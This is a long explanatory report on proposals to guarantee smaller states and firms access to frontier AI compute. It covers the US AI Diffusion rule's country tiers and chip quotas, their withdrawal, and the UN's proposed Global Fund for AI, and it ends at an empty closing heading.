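# Guaranteed access to frontier AI resources for smaller states and firms

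## What guaranteed access means and who lacks it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of developing it. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, do that work and control most of the machines it requires. Smaller actors are states and firms that lack the means or permission to develop frontier AI themselves, and they include rich countries as well as poor ones. They buy access from these companies, borrow it from others, or do without. Guaranteed access is the idea that international rules could entitle smaller actors to a minimum share of frontier AI resources. Governments have tried to write such rules for nuclear fuel, satellite orbits and vaccines, but most of the rules for AI are still proposals.

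Most of the literature uses a broader term, benefit sharing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), use it for any effort to widen or speed up international access to AI's benefits. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, add a safety condition, so their framework spreads money and technology while holding back dangerous capabilities. Unlike a guarantee, neither definition obliges anyone to supply anything.

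### What frontier AI needs

The scarcest input is compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and demand still exceeds supply, according to *AI chips*, a collection from the research organisation Epoch AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the American chip designer Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips.

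Because chips differ in computing power, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough, since chips with the same peak speed can perform differently on real work.

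Chips need electricity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the latter to the demand of 1.5 million American homes. Developers also need data and people. The largest known training sets hold more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Dennis and colleagues estimate is equivalent to about 128 million books. Leading companies pay top researchers over $1 million a year. Only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022.

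All of this takes capital. The compute for training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million. By 2026 the company's president was testifying to a planned $50 billion of compute spending in that year alone, a figure that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at triple the 2025 level. (The $78 million paid for one model's training, while the $50 billion covers everything the company does with chips.)

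AI developers need compute for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to get answers or work from it. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. An entitlement just large enough for one training run would therefore fall well short of what a developer uses. A state that only runs someone else's model avoids the cost of training, but it pays for inference as long as it uses the model, and some models do better on mathematics and reasoning when they get more inference compute.

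### The ladder of access

A supplier can provide five kinds of AI resources, which differ in how dependent they leave the recipient on the supplier. Owning chips leaves the recipient least dependent. A ministry or firm that has chips in its own building and the electricity to run them can train a model, run one, or switch to another task, and the seller can't easily take the hardware back.

Rented computing time serves the same purposes without requiring the user to own a data centre. Cloud companies sell it by the GPU-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. Dennis and colleagues consider it an advantage of cloud compute that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needed, but this leaves the renter at risk of losing access. Wealthy companies rent too. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, own very little of the hardware they use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed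 to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of one data centre belonging to its competitor xAI and part of another.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, come below machine time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone may download and run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a 2026 paper on when such release is safe, lists among its benefits that communities in developing regions can study and adapt frontier AI. Weights are more secure than rented time in that nobody can recall a file once others have copied it. But the holder gets a finished product, depends on the developer for the next one, and needs hardware to run either. Chip-hours are also rival, meaning that one user's use of an hour prevents another's, while any number of people can copy a file without depriving anyone of it. Open-weight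 models therefore complicate every comparison between AI and physical resources.

Access over the internet is the level most people already have. The customer types into an application, or connects its own software through an application programming interface (API), and the supplier's machines do the computing. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports users in nearly 150 countries. The supplier sets the price and decides whom to serve. In January 2025 OpenAI's list of supported countries left out seven UN members, including China, Iran and Venezuela, and Anthropic's list left out nine.

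The last of these is money, which is the most flexible because the recipient can spend it on any of the others or on unrelated needs such as clean water. But money doesn't guarantee access to chips, since the seller may have none left or a government may forbid the sale.

These rungs fit within the three options that Dennis and colleagues set out. Sharing resources covers chips, machine time, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Sharing access covers weights, APIs and applications. Sharing proceeds covers cash transfers, equity in AI companies and global funds. They group the reasons for sharing into three motives: economic growth and development in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control), and the geopolitical interests of the leading states, which may want partners,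 customers or signatories to safety rules.

A sponsor's motive affects which level of access it will offer. Cheap API access might do a good deal for the recipient's economic growth, but it does little for self-determination. A contract that required the recipient to use only the provider's cloud, or barred it from building competing models, could deepen its dependence. A leading state with geopolitical aims may offer access in order to create that dependence.

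### Four questions that define a guarantee

A guarantee, as distinct from a promise or a programme, has a definite answer to each of these questions:

1. Who is entitled?
2. To how much?
3. Who must supply it?
4. What happens if supply fails?

Suppose a health ministry needs 500,000 GPU-hours a year, the output of about 57 chips running day and night, for a model that reads X-rays. If it buys the time from a cloud company, the contract will specify an amount, a supplier and damages for failure, which gives the ministry something close to a guarantee until the contract ends. But the company has to be willing to sign, and when the term ends it may raise the price or prefer a bigger customer. If a foreign government donates the hours instead, the ministry pays nothing, but it has no claim to them, and the donor may drop the scheme in its next budget. Under an international guarantee, the ministry's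 country would be entitled to the hours whether or not a seller wanted its business. A named party would have to supply them even when others bid more, and a fallback, such as a reserve pool, would provide them if that party defaulted.

Most of what governments and companies now offer is aid in this sense. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) lists recent commitments, including $7.5 million from Rwanda and the Gates Foundation for an AI centre, and Current AI, a venture that governments, philanthropies and companies launched with an initial $400 million for public datasets and tools. These pledges fund programmes but do not entitle a country to any amount of compute. Political statements are even less specific. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called fair access to compute and data essential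 but did not say how much, for whom or from whom.

The amount to guarantee is hard to set because the stock of chips grows so fast. Stanford HAI estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a fixed allotment equal to 1% of the world's compute today would be about 0.3% in a year and less than 0.1% in two. A supplier could instead guarantee a percentage, but its obligation would then more than triple every year.

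Providing a remedy for a broken guarantee is harder still. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could renege, which might leave a country that had planned around the promised supply more vulnerable than if it had never had the promise. If one party controlled AI development alone and broke its agreements, others could not replace it as they could an ordinary supplier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on international control of AI, lists what recourse they would have as an open question.

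### How compute is distributed

Stanford HAI put the world's AI compute at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Who "has" this compute depends on whether one asks where the chips went, who owns them, or who uses them.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records, in figures published in October 2026, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The American share is rising, and reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is larger, about 18%, when measured by number of chips,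 because many of its chips are weaker models. An older Epoch AI estimate gave China 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025, but it used a different method and covered only part of the total, so the difference between 15% and 10% does not show a decline.

Outside these two countries, even high-income countries have little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

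Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute.

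For use, the best figures cover the five developers with the most compute.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

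These Epoch AI estimates add up to about 6.1 million, less than half of what was running. The rest serves cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and smaller developers. A guarantee might therefore draw on compute outside the frontier companies, but that compute may not remain available. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, they reach about 80% within five years. Epoch AI already suspects the two companies of driving this year's rise of about 30% in the price of a GPU-hour, which smaller renters also pay.

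### Exclusion by cost, by export control and by treaty

Cost excludes the most people, and it does so at every level of access. A year of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month in January 2025, cost at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries, and Dennis and colleagues note that only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online at all in 2023. For data centres, chips are only part of the expense. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modelled data centre finances in several countries and found that delay matters more than electricity prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American facility over $500 million. Germany, where projects wait longest, came last in their ranking. A chip subsidy would not fix that kind of exclusion, because the projects lack a grid connection.

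Export controls shut out even buyers who can pay, because they also need a licence. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim says the targets include Russia, North Korea and states under arms embargoes, and that Washington added the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and others in 2023. Some chips still get through. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Heim also points out that users don't need to have an AI chip on site, so a company that cannot import chips may still be able to rent them abroad.

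Exclusion by treaty has only been proposed. States would agree to ban frontier AI development, either entirely or outside a joint project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one such project, in which participating states train models on a shared, heavily secured cluster. Users could then reach the model directly through an API, or the project could transfer it to a licensed body in each participating state to run for local users. The second option makes each state less dependent on the central project, but it gives more organisations the weights, which weakens security somewhat. The paper also discusses what states outside the project should get, and argues that since everyone bears some of the risk of AI development, it is fair for everyone to share in the benefits.

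A state excluded by treaty can ask for something in return for its consent. A country priced out of the market has no such leverage, and a country under export controls has usually had no say in them. How much a state can ask for depends on what it gives up. A state that could never have afforded to build a frontier model gives up little by agreeing not to, while France or Japan would give up a real option and could ask for more.

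### Excluded firms and excluded states

Firms and states have different ways of dealing with these barriers. A firm can sometimes get around one by moving, opening a subsidiary, renting from a foreign cloud or selling itself to a larger company. A state cannot move, but it can tax, legislate, speed up a grid connection, sign treaties and hold a claim under international law against another state. A start-up normally has to rely on its government to make such a claim, or on a scheme that names firms as beneficiaries. A small American company priced out of the GPU market has no foreign government to complain about, and a treaty between states would probably not mention it.

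Having part of the AI supply chain on a country's territory, or in the hands of its firms, does not alone give its government control over that part. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities of firms headquartered in a country from those that take place on its territory. Swiss companies have links to nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four on its territory. A data centre full of foreign-owned chips may count towards a country's total while the country's own universities and companies wait for time on machines elsewhere.

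## The United States' quotas on AI chips for each country

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that capped how much frontier compute most countries could import. The rule was an export control meant to limit access, but it also had some elements of a guarantee, because it specified amounts, categories of buyer and how officials would treat each application.

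The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. US law also covers foreign goods produced with American technology, and for AI chips the rule extended that coverage to every destination. The United States could therefore limit what a buyer in Nairobi imported from a factory in Taiwan.

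### Three tiers of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, but relaxed the requirement for some destinations. Commentators sort the destinations into three tiers.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could import chips without a licence if they first certified that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

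Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS kept its existing restrictions on them and presumed that it would refuse any application. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 countries besides Macau. They include Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Tier 2 was every other country, including Brazil, India, Israel, Switzerland and the 17 EU members outside Tier 1. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120, but subtracting the other two tiers from the UN's 193 members leaves closer to 150.

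### The limits in chips

The rule measures chips by their "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing the rule's limits by 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

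| Limit | Applies to | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Each buyer, each calendar year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country allocation | A country's other licensed buyers together, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | The same buyers, 2025–27 | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Trusted national operator, early 2025 | Each company in each country | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
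| Trusted national operator, 2027 | Each company in each country | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

Most published conversions agree with these. Perkins Coie also equates the country allocation with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the same figures of 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000. However, *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, puts a trusted operator's limit at around 5 million TPP, a thousandth of the figure in the rule.

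Under the rule's binding text, the limit of 50,000 chips covers all three years together, although one sentence in the introduction describes BIS adding up licences "in a given calendar year", which would triple the amount. Chips imported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Faster chips each used up more of the allocation, so a country buying only chips that matched the speed of Google's TPUv7 would have reached its limit at about 22,000. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 35 times the country allocation.

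Data centre operators could avoid the country cap by becoming "validated end users", which meant passing a review by several American agencies and accepting security requirements. A company from any country outside Tier 3 could apply for national status, which gave it a separate allowance in each country where it held that status. BIS set these allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Companies from Tier 1 could apply for universal status, a single authorisation to build almost anywhere outside Tier 3. Companies with universal status could place no more than 25% of their AI compute outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies with this status also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

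The country cap therefore applied only to buyers who were neither small nor validated. An American cloud company with two million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in Kenya, nearly three times what Kenya's unvalidated buyers could have imported under the cap.

### Why a ceiling is not a floor

Until a country had used up its allocation, BIS would review applications under a "presumption of approval". After that it would refuse them. The presumption covered only how American officials would treat a sale already agreed between buyer and seller. Every application had to include a purchase order or firm contract, so a buyer without a willing seller could not apply. The rule did not set prices or require any company to sell, and it gave buyers no claim if their chips did not arrive.

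If all 150 or so capped countries had filled their allocations, they would have needed about 7.5 million H100s, more than a third of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nobody had reserved chips to fill these allocations.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided on each licence, and a country's government did not control its allocation. A foreign-owned data centre could therefore have used up the allocation before the national university applied. A cap on one buyer could leave more chips for others, but American and allied companies were best placed to buy them because they had far more money and no country cap.

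### The small-order exemption as a basic allowance

The exemption for small orders looks more like a basic allowance. Any buyer outside Tier 3 could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if it certified that it was within the limit. BIS described this as well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models, but it is a lot of compute for most other purposes. Running all year, 1,700 chips supply about 15 million GPU-hours, 30 times what the hypothetical health ministry described earlier would need to read its X-rays. These orders did not count towards the country's allocation, and the rule did not limit the number of buyers, so 30 unrelated buyers in one country could together have imported more in one year than the allocation allowed in three.

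The exemption did not help buyers who lacked the money. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, 1,700 H100s cost $51 million, not counting a building or electricity. BIS also excluded sales through distributors, which would have been awkward for organisations too small to deal directly with an exporter. Companies with the same ultimate parent shared one allowance. A hospital in Haiti or Congo could not use the exemption because its country was in Tier 3.

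For many buyers, the exemption preserved only part of a freedom that the rule was taking away. A Brazilian firm, for example, needed no licence for these chips before 2025. The exemption covers two of the four questions that define a guarantee, who may have chips and how many, but it does not specify a supplier or provide a remedy.

The exemption also has almost no track record. The US Census Bureau, which collects export filings, gave exporters a code for shipments under it in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. But exporters did not have to comply with the new licence requirement until 15 May 2025, so most buyers in Tier 2 did not need the exemption before then. The US government abandoned the rule that same week.

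### The case for quotas and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the most advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. Training such models takes large clusters of chips, so a government that controls where these clusters are built has some control over who can train the models. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

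BIS worried more about model weights, because a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. It therefore also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but did not restrict open-weight models or API access. The quotas also gave operators and governments a reason to accept American security conditions. A government that gave suitable assurances could double its country's allocation.

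The concern about diversion was well founded, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. But it does not explain why every country got the same number of chips, because both the risk of diversion and legitimate demand vary by country. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, objected to one allocation for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", and predicted a compliance nightmare. The allocation comes to roughly one H100 for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 16 Solomon Islanders, which makes little sense as a security measure and even less as a way of sharing compute fairly.

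Capped governments also objected to their rank. In January 2025, the European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule put Germany in Tier 1 and Poland in Tier 2, though both belong to NATO and the EU's single market. It was designed to keep operators from Tier 2 countries about a year behind the frontier, even if they met every security condition. That lag could matter more than the size of the quota to a government that wants its own firms to compete in frontier AI.

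### Withdrawal and the deals that followed

BIS announced the end of the rule on 12 May 2025, after considerable pushback from American allies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The rule then remained in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months. Older controls remained in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance from May 2026 confirming that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

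The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company could buy more computing power than the old quota allowed for a whole country.

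The administration also set up an American AI exports programme by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, supported by federal financing. A buyer may get a good offer but is not entitled to one. Buying the whole package from American suppliers also makes it harder to switch later.

Even China's access improved somewhat in January 2026, when BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says exporters must show that the processing power they send will not exceed 50% of what goes to customers in the United States for use there. This is another ceiling, set as a proportion instead of a fixed amount.

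The largest change for a formerly capped country came in July 2026, when the United States stopped requiring the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, to have licences for AI chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, Reuters). American companies operating there, such as Amazon and xAI, are also exempt. The Commerce Department publicly cited the UAE's help against Iran, including its "key role" in the American-Israeli strikes that began in February, and Emirati investment of over $1 trillion in the United States. The department also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. Senator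 Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the decision.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on rented compute. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one towards this threshold, which equals about 760 H100s, less than half of the old small-order exemption.

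The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It also introduced licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore receive chips in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor there needs one.

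### Coercion through supply

In the AI Diffusion rule, the United States wanted assurances that other governments would protect the chips, as a cautious seller might ask of any buyer. A state that depends on one supplier may worry that the supplier will threaten to withhold chips to change its behaviour on some other matter, but the rule's conditions were not of this kind. Some treaty proposals would go further than the rule and make chip imports conditional on following AI safety rules.

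The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the easing of chip controls on the UAE as a reward for military support. Nothing in the published reasons shows that Washington threatened to cut the UAE off. But if a country can get licence-free chips by helping in a war, other governments have reason to think they could lose their own access to chips by refusing to help.

Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that already provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster note that the control also covers later transfers and changes of use, even when the person holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Owning chips therefore gives less independence from the supplier than it seems to. The United States can refuse to let an operator in Malaysia buy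 any more, and an AI data centre that can't buy new chips soon falls behind. So far Washington has used this power to control who uses the chips, but it could also use it to press unrelated demands.

The United States' power to restrict chip sales is limited. Chipmakers lose revenue when their government blocks a sale, and the US government dropped the AI Diffusion rule amid protests from industry and allies. Buyers can also look for chips elsewhere or run open-weight models on the hardware they have. These limits protect large customers best. The UAE could offer investment and military help, while the Solomon Islands have little that Washington or Nvidia needs.

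The end of the quotas had mixed effects for small states. Most could again buy chips without a licence, which was better than a cap for a country with money and a willing seller. But the quotas had also limited the discretion of American officials, who were to presume approval of up to 50,000 H100s for any Tier 2 country, even one that had not supported the latest war. Officials also had to publish how much of each allocation remained. Brazil and the four other countries added in November 2026 have no such quota. BIS put the rule adding them on public display on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

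## The United Nations fund proposal and China's AI cooperation organization

The American quotas limited how many chips a country could buy, which made little difference to countries that could barely afford any. Two newer programmes would help those countries directly. The United Nations wants a Global Fund for AI that would give the poorest states a basic capacity to use and adapt the technology. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and promised training and applications. By December 2026 the UN fund was still a proposal, and the published summaries of WAICO's founding agreement did not mention compute.

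### From a "floor" to a voluntary fund

The idea of a UN fund came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In September 2024 the group recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning that a country would have enough capacity to understand what AI could do for it, adapt or build models for local needs and take part in international projects. The group also wanted governments and companies to pool contributions in kind.

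That same month, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it, they asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options". This was a much weaker step than creating a fund, because governments asked only for funding ideas and excluded mandatory contributions.

Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet, few experts and usually no national AI strategy, while tier 4 countries develop their own large models. The fund would mostly help tier 0 countries reach tier 1, where a university or ministry has basic compute and runs pilot projects in fields such as health or farming. Guterres put the initial cost at $1 billion to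 $3 billion over two to four years. The fund could close once it met its goals.

Each country would receive what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which consists of skills, compute, data, models, a national strategy and international partnerships. This is the closest the UN's plans come to a guaranteed minimum. Guterres does not give an amount for any part of it, though he expects it to be about the same size in every country at first. The AI Diffusion rule drew complaints for treating India and the Solomon Islands alike, and this plan has the same problem on a smaller scale. The least developed countries range from Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, to Ethiopia, with more than 120 million. Equal grants are easier to defend as a first step, because even a tiny country needs a few trained officials and somewhere to run a model.

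Guterres suggests providing compute through a small amount of local hardware, supplemented by cloud services. Most recipients would therefore depend on rented cloud computing, which the provider can withdraw.

### Who would pay

Governments and philanthropies would supply most of the money. Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. To raise $1 billion a year at those rates, the participating companies would need $2 trillion to $10 trillion in annual transactions. He modeled the idea on an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Unlike that charge, which governments impose on passengers, the companies' donations would be voluntary.

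The UN's Cali Fund shows how little a fund that relies on companies can raise. It asks companies that profit from genetic data, such as drug and cosmetics makers, to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover towards protecting nature. Its designers said it could raise $1 billion a year. It opened in February 2025, and by October 2026 it had collected $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI said a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The pharmaceutical industry's trade federation instead blamed the fund's design, including its overlap with existing law. Either problem could affect an AI fund that relied on companies.

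Voluntary funds do better when governments are the main donors. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, another of Guterres's models, has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. It releases money as recipients meet agreed targets, and he suggests that the AI fund do the same. Such a rule protects donors from waste, since a ministry that missed its targets could lose its grant, but it would not penalize donors that stopped contributing.

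One of the options, AI development bonds, would bind donors as well. Guterres bases the proposal on bonds that pay for vaccines. Donor governments make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges to fund vaccination programmes immediately. This nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in the scheme's first five years. Similar bonds would protect an AI fund from cuts in donors' later budgets, but no particular country would have a claim on the money, because the fund would still choose its projects.

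Companies could also give compute credits. Under a matching scheme, they would provide services at cost or below market rates to countries that asked for them, in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. A start-up in Malawi might get a year of discounted computing time and then find that moving its software to another provider costs more than it saved.

### What $3 billion would buy

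In the *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, the top of his range. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion.

H100 rental prices vary by provider and contract. At an illustrative $3 an hour, the whole $3 billion would buy a billion GPU-hours, or about 114,000 chips running continuously for a year. At $2 it would buy 1.5 billion hours, and at $4, 750 million. OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at that scale it would use a billion GPU-hours in 24 days.

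A billion GPU-hours would meet a larger share of the need in small countries. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked and developing, or small islands, and Guterres expects most recipients to come from this group. If the fund spent a quarter of its money on compute and divided that compute equally among them over four years, each would get about 680,000 GPU-hours a year. That is somewhat more than the hypothetical health ministry described earlier would use to read its X-rays. It would be useful to a country that had no compute, but it would be too little to develop a frontier model.

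The fund is also tiny compared with industry spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The fund's $3 billion is 0.4% of that. The companies' spending also buys buildings and chips that last for years, while rented hours can be used only once. If the fund bought H100s instead, at the $30,000 each assumed earlier, it could afford 100,000, with nothing left for electricity or a building. The AI Diffusion rule would have let a single country with suitable government assurances import that many chips.

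### What governments agreed in New Delhi and Geneva

The New Delhi summit was the first in its series of international AI summits to be held in a developing country. Its declaration supported voluntary, non-binding initiatives on access, including the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the Trusted AI Commons and the Global AI Impact Commons, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. None of these gives a country a right to compute. The summit also recorded $250 billion in investment pledges for AI infrastructure, more than 80 times the UN fund's target, but the pledges were for projects in India, and investors will expect a return.

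The United States made a different offer in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, urged countries to pursue what he called real AI sovereignty by building on American technology. He also said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that all 193 member states could take part and that delegations came from 163 countries. Organisers had gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first,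 while most other groups put safety first. In Geneva, Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries, which would be a guarantee if someone were obliged to provide it.

No one took on such a duty. The co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published their conclusions in September. They called sustained investment and access to relevant technologies essential, according to the summary in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and listed computing power among the gaps that determine which countries benefit from AI. These conclusions record where the co-chairs saw views converging and do not commit any government to pay. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas.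 UN members have not yet authorised a third.

Some analysts see more promise in smaller groups. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool computing hardware and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. One example it gives is Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. A coalition can begin before all 193 UN member governments agree. But countries with hardly any hardware have little to pool, so a richer partner would have to join and share its own.

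### Positions by December 2026

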